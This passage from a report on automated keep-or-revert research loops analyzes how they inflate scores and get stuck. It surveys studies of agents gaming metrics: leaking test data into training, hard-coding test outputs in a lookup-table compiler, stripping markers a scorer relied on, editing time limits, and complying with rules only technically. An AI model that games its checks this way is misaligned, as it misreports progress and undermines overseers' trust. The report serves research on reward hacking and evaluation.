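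Autoresearch tries one edit at a time, so K = 1 and κ is zero. The formula then gives no overstatement, because a single measurement is right on average. The bias arises when the loop keeps only the measurements that came out well.

Hu and Tang give an example with a single candidate change. Let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error, and suppose the change truly makes the system worse by e. It looks like an improvement only if a lucky error exceeds e, which happens 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the loop keeps the harmful change and records an average gain of about 0.53e.

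The loop also overstates real improvements. In a contest that Zanolini and Le simulated, the gains measured in the runs that decided acceptance totaled more than twice the true progress.

### Drift and lock-in

Now suppose that every proposal makes the model worse by e, and that the loop measures the incumbent again each round. Over 100 rounds it accepts about 16 changes. If e is 0.001 bits per byte, the logged improvements total about 0.008, while the model has become 0.016 worse. Hu and Tang prove more generally that if all proposals are equally harmful and the loop draws a new selection set each round, accuracy declines steadily while every accepted change measures as a gain.

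Most loops do not draw new data, and autoresearch keeps the incumbent's original score. If the baseline's score in the example happened to be exactly right, the first harmful change leaves the system at a true level of -e but with a recorded score of +0.53e.

- A second change that costs e would bring the true level to -2e. It needs a lucky error above 2.53e to get in, and its chance falls from 16 percent to 0.6 percent.
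- A change that repairs the damage would bring the true level back to zero. It needs an error above 0.53e, so the loop accepts it only 30 percent of the time. Against the incumbent's true level, its chance would be 84 percent.

The lucky score therefore protects the loop from further bad changes, but it also makes the loop reject good ones. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It is stronger when later candidates don't inherit the incumbent's luck. If an instruction happens to suit 16 particular questions, its rewrites may keep much of that advantage. In a training loop, an edit that changes the random draws loses the lucky starting weights, so lock-in could be stronger there than in the loops Hu and Tang studied.

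Their evidence for it is indirect. They compared how much the gains from accepted changes were overstated with the model's prediction for a fresh selection set. For changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the data, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items and 3.2 with 64, close to the predicted 9.0 and 3.8. Individual settings differed from the prediction by as much as six points. For later changes that had to beat an already selected incumbent, the overstatement was smaller than predicted, at 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items. This would be expected if luck had inflated the incumbent's score and made it harder to beat.

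It's less clear that the higher bar hurt Hu and Tang's final results much. Late in their runs, 14 percent of the candidates were better than the incumbent by up to 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out measurement, and the loop accepted almost none of them. But when they drew a new selection set every round, in one setting with three seeds, the final result was no better.

### What the loops reported and what they gained

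The model depends on how good the proposals are, and most were bad in Hu and Tang's loops. Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in the main experiments, rewrote their own instructions or those of a smaller model. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the instruction already in use. With 16 selection items, 1 to 51 percent of the winning rewrite's measured lead over the others was real.

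Hu and Tang then ran a confirmatory study, after fixing its design and hypotheses in a dated plan. It used four combinations of model and task. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 types, and in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems. They ran each combination with eight random seeds and measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

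The final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out data when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

| Model and task | Fall in inflation, 16 to 256 items | Rise in held-out gain, 16 to 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 15.9 points | 10.5 points |
| 7B, TREC | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 14.7 | 1.6 (not significant) |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 10.5 (p = 0.058) | no prediction |

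The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, but not detectably on GSM8K, where no loop gained more than about three points. Hu and Tang had also expected the 16-item loops on Banking77 to end below their starting accuracy, as an earlier experiment suggested. Those loops ended 0.6 points lower on average, well within the noise, and only four of the eight runs lost accuracy. The stricter acceptance rules Hu and Tang tried did not beat plain keep-or-revert over whole runs.

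The steady decline that is possible in theory did not appear reliably, at least with a reused selection set. On Banking77, the loop made no real progress while its own score rose by 12.5 points. On TREC, the 16-item loops made real gains of about 14 points, but their own scores rose by more than that.

Stronger starting points made the problem worse. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction that one of its own earlier runs had produced. Few rewrites could improve on that instruction, but scores still varied by chance as much as before. They found the same bias in two widely used prompt optimizers: GEPA, which rewrites instructions after analyzing failures, and MIPROv2, which searches among a fixed set of proposals. The table gives gains in accuracy points with a 16-item selection set.

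| Method and starting point | Task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent instruction | TREC | 12.5 | -2.2 |
| Loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | -0.9 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
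| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | -1.6 |

These numbers measure the error in the score GEPA uses internally. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this error does not undermine them. GEPA's real gains on TREC were also about the same with 16, 64 or 256 validation items (18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points in the longer runs). Each test takes less compute with a small validation set, so GEPA could try many more programs, and the extra search seems to have made up for the extra noise. In these experiments, noise distorted the loops' reported scores much more consistently than it reduced their real gains.

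A few items kept out of selection can correct the gain a loop reports. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 such items, which took a tenth of a 16-item loop's evaluation budget. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as many of the gains being measured.

### A model compared with itself

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) came close to running the noise-only example on a real system. They audited self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, to find out which problems the model had learned to solve and which it could no longer solve. As a control, they ran the same tests twice on a copy of Qwen3-8B that had not been self-trained.

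On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. The model was set to give its most likely answer every time, so nothing should have changed. Most of the changes came from the server processing several requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a direct test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues judged each problem by 128 sampled answers instead of one, the model in the same comparison appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

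Luck still distorted a different statistic, even with more sampling. Researchers sometimes say that training has expanded a model's abilities if the trained model solves a problem that the original never solved in many attempts. The untrained copy "expanded" in this way on 7 of 25 competition problems, each with a single lucky success in 128 attempts.

Requiring two successes brought the false expansions to zero in one comparison, but over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still gave a false rate of 5.8 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the value of each statistic when nothing has changed, and do so more than once.

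The audit covered three rounds of training with no keep-or-revert decisions, so its rates don't apply to autoresearch. The same control can be used there, though, and some gains in the audit remained with it in place. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely solved, while training on the original model's own answers improved results on at most two.

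### How much carries over to training code

Hu and Tang studied loops that edited instructions, and they say they have not examined code. Much of the noise in their loops also came from small selection sets. Given how often their rewrites changed answers, a comparison on 16 items has a standard error of 4 to 11 points, compared with 1 to 3 points on 256 items.

Autoresearch evaluates each model on about 21 million tokens. Suppose the losses of two models typically differ by about half a nat per token, in either direction. If the tokens were independent, the choice of text would cause an error of about 0.0001 nats in the average difference. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the actual error is larger, but it should still be very small. The inflation of 13 to 20 points therefore has no direct counterpart in val_bpb.

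More evaluation text doesn't remove the luck of the training seed, though. Thomas used the same test set for every seed, and the losses still differed. Held-out text doesn't expose this luck either, because a model with fortunate starting weights can be truly better on any text. Its inflation would be close to zero, and it would correctly pass the bounds of Bertran, Roth and Wu, which concern how a given model performs on fresh data. But the recipe doesn't carry the gain over to other models. Someone who only wants that one model can keep the gain, but Karpathy wants to apply the agent's changes to larger models, and seed 137 is useless for that.

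Training again with new seeds tests for this kind of luck, and Karpathy's 20 changes passed a version of this test when they also improved a 24-layer model. Starting weights that happened to suit a 12-layer model could not have helped the larger one, so at least some of the changes were real improvements.

Thirty runs of the unchanged script on his machine, each with a different seed, would take about two and a half hours and give the standard deviation of the noise to within about 13 percent. That would be enough to tell which row of the table of assumed spreads applies to an H100, and which steps in the overnight log are too small to trust after a single run.

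## The case that a loop collects gaming edits and builds on them

Retraining with new seeds exposes an edit that raised the score by luck, but not one that raised it by cheating. If an agent copies some of the scoring text into the training data, the model will score better with every seed, so the edit will stay in the code and the agent will build later edits on top of it.

Some researchers and developers worry that keep-or-revert loops both accept such gaming edits and help them accumulate. A loop compares each new version's score with the incumbent's, so it protects a gaming edit from removal and rewards the agent for extending it.

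### How an exploit protects itself

Suppose a program classifies images with a true accuracy of 0.80, and a loop tries the following edits in order.

| Edit | True accuracy | False gain | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | |
| Leak scoring data into training | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | keep |
| Rewrite the code better, without the leak | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | revert |
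| Make the same improvement, but leave the leak in | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.88 | keep |
| Widen the leak at some cost to the program | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.89 | keep |

The rewrite without the leak is better than anything before it, and the loop throws it away. In general, the loop keeps an edit if

```
change in true accuracy + change in false gain > 0
```

An edit that removes a false gain of 0.05 must therefore improve the program by more than 0.05 to survive. An honest edit that leaves the leak alone doesn't have to offset a lost gain, so the loop can still make real progress as long as the leak stays. The last edit makes the program worse, but the loop keeps it because widening the leak raises the score by more than the damage lowers it.

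A leak can cause stronger lock-in than luck does, because it is part of the code and later versions inherit it in full.

Ten gaming edits worth 0.005 each, spread over a hundred rounds, would raise the score to 0.85 just as the single leak did, and the true accuracy would still be 0.80. Someone scanning the log for suspicious jumps would probably look into a gain of 0.05, but a gain of 0.005 looks like ordinary tuning.

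Small gaming edits are easier to remove, though. A rewrite that truly adds 0.03 can remove five of them and beat the incumbent by 0.005. If it removes six, it only ties, and the loop reverts it. Honest rewrites can therefore remove a few gaming edits at a time if they happen to touch them, but a fresh start from clean code has to make up the whole 0.05 at once.

### Kinds of gaming edit

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort the tricks they found in research agents' transcripts into eight categories. Most of the tricks that matter for training code fall into four groups. The examples come from their paper.

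| Kind | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed choice | try several random seeds and report the best | training again with new seeds |
| Leakage | add the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times | data the agent could not reach |
| Special-casing the tests | force the predictions to match the test set's known mix of classes | fresh data with a different mix |
| Changing the scorer or the limits | edit the grader to count only the best seed instead of the average | an untouched scorer and the original limits |

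Preventing leakage and protecting the scorer require separate defences. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning engineering agents, has a setting for each. In one, an untouched external copy of the scorer computes the result, but the training code can still read the test files. The other blocks the training code from reading those files but lets the agent edit the scorer. Only a setting with both restrictions prevents both leakage and scorer edits, and autoresearch as published enforces neither restriction.

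A gaming edit can be a tiny part of a run. In the 169 transcripts that Li and colleagues collected, the median run had 264 commands, one of which was a trick. But they planted the tricks themselves in 128 of those runs, so the median partly reflects their design.

The best-known example of an agent changing its limits is from 2024, when The AI Scientist sometimes responded to experiments that ran too long by trying to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. Lu and colleagues had put few restrictions on the code it could run. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The last two were mistakes rather than gaming, since they didn't raise any score.

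The AI Scientist had no incumbent to beat, so a longer time limit gave no version a lasting advantage, but in autoresearch it would. If an agent extended training from five minutes to six, the model would probably predict text better, even on held-out data. Every later experiment would inherit the extra minute, and an edit that restored the limit would look like a change for the worse.

Behaviour like this is older than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results from across machine learning, many from systems that learn by trial and error. Some are genuine discoveries, such as an unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo, while others satisfy the letter of a task but not its purpose. An agent can therefore game a task without intending to cheat if its search favours whatever scores well.

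### Tennis: an exploit that grew

The most detailed record of gaming edits building up concerns a program that predicts tennis matches. *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes a loop, modelled on Karpathy's, that improved the program over 33 rounds. The program learned from about 245,000 past matches, and the loop scored it on 942 recent ones.

The score was ROC-AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate wins from losses. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the starting version scored 0.7454. In each round, a new agent read the instructions, the code and a log of earlier attempts, then made its edit.

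| Rounds | What the agents added | Average gain per kept edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | separate settings for the men's and women's tours, recent form, models for conditions such as clay courts | 0.0014 |
| 16–21 | models for narrower groups, such as clay-court matches in the round of 16 | 0.0016 |
| from 22 | models for individual tournaments | 0.0069 |
| 30–33 | fixed corrections to the predictions for particular tournaments and rounds | 0.0153 |

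The score rose from 0.7609 after round 11 to 0.8523 after round 33. In rounds 16 to 21, the agents were already fitting the program to the particular matches in the selection set, but their average gain was almost the same as in the honest rounds, so an alarm for unusually large gains would have missed it. Oak notes that each change looked defensible on its own, which makes this close to the case of ten small edits.

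In round 22, the number of specialist models jumped from 7 to 18. One of them completely overrode the general model for the Delray Beach tournament, where the selection set had perhaps five matches. By round 33, the code contained 122 fixed corrections. One of them, for quarter-finals in Dubai, was large enough to raise a predicted 50 percent chance of winning to 98 percent.

The code made each step easier than the last. Once the code could train a separate model for clay courts, an agent could add one for Delray Beach in a few lines, and once it had a list of corrections, each new correction took a single line. Oak also suspects that agents saw increasingly dubious edits in the history and took them as a sign of what was acceptable. This is plausible because the agents could learn about earlier rounds only from the code and the log, but Oak did not test it by hiding the history.

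Oak describes the corrections as rewriting the referee, because the scoring function was in a file the agents could edit. But the code in the post changes the predictions that go into the scoring formula, not the formula itself. This is special-casing the tests, and locking the scoring function, as Oak later did, would not prevent it. Oak also set limits on the predictions, including a maximum of 0.99, but the 98 percent prediction for Dubai would have been below that maximum.

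After the fixes, the score was 0.7449, slightly below where the loop had started. About 200 more rounds under stricter rules raised it to 0.7611. The original loop's reported gain of 0.107 was about seven times the gain from the stricter loops.

Even the gain that did not come from gaming is uncertain, because it was only 0.016 and a score from so few matches has a standard error of roughly 0.017. Comparing two versions on the same matches removes only some of that error.

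### When no honest version can win

Oak's account shows agents extending an exploit, but it doesn't support the other half of the argument, that the loop rejects honest work because of an exploit.

A developer who writes as suzuke came closer to showing this with Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The agent had to write a program that trains a neural network by playing against itself and then uses the network to choose moves. The score was a weighted win rate against three opponents, with 70 percent of the weight on a conventional search program that looks four moves ahead.

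In the second round, the agent wrote its own strong search program, which spent no time on training and ignored the network. The program scored 99.3 and became the incumbent.

suzuke then changed the scorer to require at least 30 seconds of training and at least one call to the network. The agent called the network, discarded the answer and went on using its search program. Only when suzuke required at least ten calls over three test moves did the agent use the network properly. Its honest versions climbed from 11.3 to 26.7 and then stalled. suzuke puts the ceiling at about 30, because no network could learn to beat the four-move search program in five minutes of training.

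Under the original scorer, then, no honest version could have replaced the incumbent, even with more rounds. When suzuke told the agent in the prompt that it must use the network, the agent found ways to comply only technically.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what suzuke wanted, though. If the goal was only a program that plays Gomoku well, the search program met it, and keeping it was correct.

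An experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does not have this ambiguity. The researchers had a coding agent rewrite its own program to try to fix a fault in its underlying language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and made-up results instead of running the tool.

The program added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted this as an imitated tool call. An agent that used tools every time and never imitated a call would score 2.0.

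Version 96 reduced the fault and scored 1.67 without gaming. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the markers the scorer needed to detect imitation, against its instructions. The agent could not see the checking code while editing. Gaming was more frequent when Zhang and colleagues left that code visible.

A keep-or-revert loop would have replaced version 96 with version 114 and then rejected every later version, since 2.0 is the maximum score. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not get stuck this way because it keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them. But it chooses high-scoring versions more often, so a false score still diverts effort from versions that did not game the metric.

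### SpecBench

People are more likely to write about a loop that cheated than one that didn't, so a few striking cases are weak evidence of how common cheating is. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI built SpecBench, released in May 2026, to measure cheating across many runs.

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and visible tests that check its features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, which the specification also requires. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. For every task, Zhao and colleagues have a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

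Their measure is

```
gap = share of visible tests passed - share of hidden tests passed
```

In this report's terms, the visible tests are the selection set and the gap is inflation. Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with the single chain, keep-or-revert and AIDE's tree search, in about 2,000 runs. Nearly all combinations passed almost all the visible tests, and only the hidden tests showed how much they differed.

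The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap increased by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some short tasks had difficult combinations of features.

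No search method was consistently safest. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points whichever method it used. With Codex, keep-or-revert produced the largest gap, and tree search gave the best results on hidden tests. With OpenCode, tree search had the largest gap, while the other two methods did better on hidden tests.

Longer searches did not close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average gap in the middle half of the runs. It rose late in the search under the single chain and tree search, but stayed flatter under keep-or-revert. It never reached zero under any of the three methods, and the worst gaps often grew.

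Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the SQL database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed it on several others.

The C compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler only recognised those test programs and looked up their outputs.

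| Version from the same run | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The genuine compiler was written first, but AIDE returned the table because it had the higher visible score. The same thing happens in the worked example, though the numbers here are much larger. To outscore the table, the genuine compiler would have had to pass almost every visible test.

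### How much of the gap is gaming?

Exploits like the lookup table were rare. When Zhao and colleagues examined the programs, they found many more programs whose features worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, a common term for gaming a score. That seems too broad to me.

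When an agent writes parts that don't fit together, it may have failed at a hard task. Weaker models had larger gaps on average, as one would expect if the gap partly measures skill.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The suite of over 900 programs used in its development contained only valid ones, so nobody had checked for this. The gap appeared even though there is no sign of gaming.

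A program that doesn't game the tests but is incomplete can still stop a ratchet. Once a version passes every visible test, no later version can score higher, so the loop will reject even a rewrite that makes the features work together. This might also explain why the typical gap stayed flatter under keep-or-revert, since a version with the top score would never be replaced. The rule may instead have protected good versions from damage. The published curves fit both explanations.

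Training code differs from these tasks in two ways. val_bpb has no ceiling that a loop could reach in practice, so a real improvement can always improve the score unless it disturbs an exploit. Karpathy's `train.py` is also shorter than any reference program in SpecBench. If the trend with size applies to training code at all, it is a greater concern for the much longer code at frontier labs.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint with SpecBench, is closer to training code. Agents rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's operations on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, while a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. Some edits made kernels faster in ways that could break training, such as by disabling gradients, the signals a network learns from.

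After 10 steps of search, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Zhao and colleagues write that once an agent has found an exploit, later steps often "build on" it.

The growing difference fits that account but doesn't prove it. It would also grow if agents found an isolated exploit on one task after another. And not every failure to speed up training involves an exploit, because a kernel can really be faster and still make no difference to a model that spends little time running it. A direct test would be to remove an exploit from the code halfway through a run and compare what the agent builds with and without it.

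### Loops that gamed less over time

Keeping the best version does not always lead to more gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for eight days in which one agent rewrote another's code. The second agent worked on machine learning and programming tasks and could see a public score for each task, but the loop graded it on private data and kept a rewrite only if that grade improved. The loop kept seven of the 99 rewrites.

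Srikanth and colleagues then gave three versions a kernel test that was similar to the one in the earlier study and had played no part in the selection. The starting agent gamed 55 percent of the 38 cases (21), the version from step 47 gamed 39 percent, and the final version gamed 32 percent (12). The sample is small, but gaming clearly fell, whereas the argument predicts a rise. A likely reason is that an agent whose solutions fit only the public score would do badly on the private grade, so the loop selected against one kind of gaming without being instructed to.

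One of the changes in the final version fixed a scorer that, on one task, let a single failed test case crash the scoring of all the others. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the scorer instead of exploiting it. That is true of this patch, but the loop would also have kept an exploit, because the acceptance rule could not distinguish between two edits that both raise the grade.

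Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* offers evidence from real training code. Agents competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. In earlier runs, some agents had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test for a record. Prime Intellect then fixed the seeds, put the checking program out of the agents' reach and required eight training runs for each record. An automated monitor reviewed the new runs every hour, and none of its hundreds of reports identified cheating.

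The best agents in those runs also made the ratchet less one-way by retesting earlier changes after adopting a new one and removing any that no longer helped. One agent, Kimi K3, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a newer change had made them useless. Retesting removes edits that scored well by luck or no longer help, but it would leave a working exploit in place, because removing the exploit would lower the score.

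## The case that a loop's main fault is getting stuck

Retesting can show an agent that an old change no longer helps, but it can't show what the agent would have found if it had started somewhere else. A loop could keep only real, well-measured improvements and still finish far from the best version within its reach, because each kept change affects which changes look good next. The result of a run therefore depends on which edits the agent happened to try and keep early, which is called path dependence.

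### Two changes that only work together

Suppose the incumbent has a val_bpb of 0.990. Edit A alone makes the score worse by 0.004, and edit B alone makes it worse by 0.003, but together they improve it by 0.010.

| Version | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.990 | |
| A alone | 0.994 | revert |
| B alone | 0.993 | revert |
| A and B in one edit | 0.980 | keep |

If the effects added up, the two edits together would make the result 0.007 worse, but the actual result is 0.017 better than that. Many settings in training code depend on each other in this way. For example, a larger batch means fewer updates in five minutes, and it may help only with a learning rate that would be too high for the smaller batch.

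A loop that tries A and B separately rejects both. To find the pair by blind search, it would have to test combinations. Fifty possible edits make 1,225 pairs, which would take more than four days to test at twelve experiments an hour. A language model has an advantage over blind search because it may already have learned that the two settings belong together, and it can change both in one edit. Autoresearch allows such an edit, but AIDE's rule of one "atomic" change at a time discourages it.

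Luck can also get a loop past the obstacle. Suppose the incumbent's recorded score is accurate. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.001, A alone will beat 0.990 about three times in 100,000 tries. If the standard deviation is 0.005, A will beat it about one time in five, and after accepting A the loop will probably keep B as well. The same noise that fills a log with false gains can therefore help a loop out of a dead end. Simulated annealing, an older search method, deliberately accepts some worse steps for this purpose, mostly early in the search.

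### When an early success blocks a better idea

A kept change can also block a better one. Suppose edit C adds layers to the model and edit D widens the layers. Either helps alone, but each slows training, and a model that is both deeper and wider needs more than five minutes to train.

| Order | After the first edit | Second edit added on top | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then D | 0.987 | 0.988, revert | 0.987 |
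| D, then C | 0.982 | 0.988, revert | 0.982 |

Both runs tried the same two ideas, and one finished 0.005 behind the other. The log of the run that finished behind also records D as a failure, although D was the better idea.

The acceptance rule doesn't make this inevitable. If the agent removed C and added D in a single edit, the new version would score 0.982 and the loop would keep it. An autoresearch agent is allowed to rewrite all of `train.py`, so it could reach any better version of that file. The loop gets stuck when the agent stops proposing edits that would lead to a better version.

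### Extending what already scored

An agent has reasons to stay with a direction that has worked. The code to support it is already written, and the log shows that it raised the score. In Oak's tennis loop, each specialist model made the next one easier to add. The Apple version of autoresearch tells the agent to rewind only very sparingly, so a fresh start is a last resort.

Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, measured how much such habits hurt results by comparing three agents with random search, which picked a random value for a hyperparameter at each step. Each had four and a quarter hours, enough for about 50 five-minute runs, and Saponati repeated every condition ten times. GPT-5.5 and gpt-5.3-codex-spark beat random search, but gpt-5.3-codex did worse.

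The losing agent spent most of its time tuning the learning rate, while the other two also changed the model's structure. The most effective idea was to make the model deeper. Agents that had a larger share of their edits accepted did not necessarily reach a lower val_bpb, as one would expect if some of them made small, safe gains and did not try for large ones. The Qwen agent that Ferreira and colleagues restricted to 14 hyperparameters also lost to random search, so knowledge of machine learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will search better than random.

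In another experiment, Saponati broke the scorer so that it always returned the same number. All three agents then explored more widely, including changes to architecture and speed that they had rarely tried before. They could evidently have proposed these changes earlier, but a score that sometimes improved had kept them trying familiar ones. The comparison is small, with only three completed runs for one agent, but it suggests that feedback can narrow a search.

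### A plateau with a different cause

A loop can stop improving for reasons other than a lack of ideas. A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly ran autoresearch overnight on a rented processor. The agent kept nine of 40 changes, which improved the validation loss by 5.9 percent, but experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping.

The developer found that a linter, a program that automatically tidies code, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The agent checked the differences recorded in git rather than the file that ran, and never noticed. It went on proposing ideas and logging plausible results.

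In a keep-or-revert loop, a hidden change like this handicaps new edits. If the lower rate worsened scores by 0.002 bits per byte, an edit had to gain more than that to beat an incumbent measured before the interference began. Rerunning the incumbent would have exposed the problem at once, because its score would have got worse without any edit.

It's less certain that the linter caused the plateau. Even if one edit in five still helped, nine in a row would fail 13 percent of the time. The developer puts the loss at about four hours, but nine experiments take only 45 minutes of training, so either the linter had interfered for much longer or most of those hours passed between runs. A person reading the log could easily have concluded that the agent had run out of good ideas.

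### Do identical runs end in different places?

If early choices matter a great deal, repeated runs from the same starting point should finish far apart. But when Ferreira and colleagues ran searches on Karpathy's script, repetitions finished within roughly 0.002 of each other, about a seventh of the improvement from a day of search. They ran only three repetitions per method, and two runs can reach the same score with different code, but the order of discoveries seems to have made little difference to the final score on that task.

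Agents on other tasks vary far more. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (October 2026) covers nine combinations of agent and model, each run three times on 65 tasks that involve making software faster. The same combination scored zero in one run and above zero in another on 23 to 51 percent of the tasks, depending on the combination. The average score was 34.8, while the average of the best run on each task was 53.7. Restarting would therefore have helped a lot if someone could tell which run was best. Part of the 19-point difference is the usual bias from picking the highest score, and the comparison doesn't show whether one run three times as long would have done as well.

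Some of the variation between runs may also be illusory. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 312 runs on one machine learning task, 52 for each pairing of agent and model. The agents tuned their programs on a single year of flight data. When the experimenters scored the same programs on flights from 2007, the spread between runs halved, so part of the original spread came from programs fitting the first year's data in different ways.

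Unlike these comparisons, an experiment by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, changed the order of events while holding everything else fixed. The agents they tested browse websites rather than edit code. They write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. On the WebArena benchmark, an agent without notes completed 54.8 percent of the tasks. A note-taking method called ReasoningBank raised that to 56.3 percent when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method finished 4.5 percentage points below the agent without notes.

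The usual order happens to run from easy tasks to hard ones, so early notes came mostly from successes. Some notes were also wrong for the setting, such as those that recommended using a website's programming interface when the agent could only click and type in a browser. Giving the note-writer more information about the setting and the tasks recovered 31 percent of the loss. An autoresearch log could mislead an agent in a similar way, because a note that a higher learning rate failed may be true of the model at round 10 but no longer hold by round 50.

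Ye and colleagues also found that note-taking increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, which they attribute to early randomness compounding over time. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each standard deviation comes from three runs and the two methods they tested share the same baselines. Variation rose in 10 of 12 cases with ReasoningBank but in only 7 of 12 with the other method, close to the 6 expected by chance.

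The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions, so its results can help test whether being able to go back helps. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists the best results from the system's released records. The full system's best version solved 100 of 200 programming tasks, while the best version from a run without open-ended exploration solved 14 of 60. The difference is large, but the weaker run built each version on the latest one, even if it was worse. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this kind of single chain than about keep-or-revert, which returns to its best version.

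### Does a wider search score better?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions. The runs used 264,000 hours of processor time. The researchers looked at the first five programs an agent planned and measured the variety of model types with Shannon entropy:

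```
diversity = - sum of p × log2(p) over all model types

p = share of plans that use the type
```

If every plan uses the same type, diversity is 0 bits. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the results fall into two clusters, with the stronger language models high on both measures and the weaker ones low on both. Stronger models may have more ideas and also write better code, so the variety might not have caused the medals.

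Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with ten seeds each. They kept the language model the same but changed the prompt in half the runs to ask for similar ideas instead of different ones.

| Search method | Medal rate, varied ideas | Medal rate, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

A fall of 6.9 points over 22 competitions is about one and a half competitions, and roughly half of the decline came from just two competitions. In both, the agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. So variety helped largely by protecting agents from ideas they couldn't implement, which is a more modest benefit than leading them to a better optimum.

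The rows of the table are more relevant to the ratchet. Monte Carlo tree search spends part of its effort on branches that currently look worse, which should help if greedy search often gets stuck. It beat greedy search by only 1.5 points, about a third of one competition. However, both methods started from five separate drafts, so greedy search already had some protection against getting stuck. Autoresearch starts from a single script, and the experiment didn't test greedy search from a single starting point.

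### When agents have to invent something

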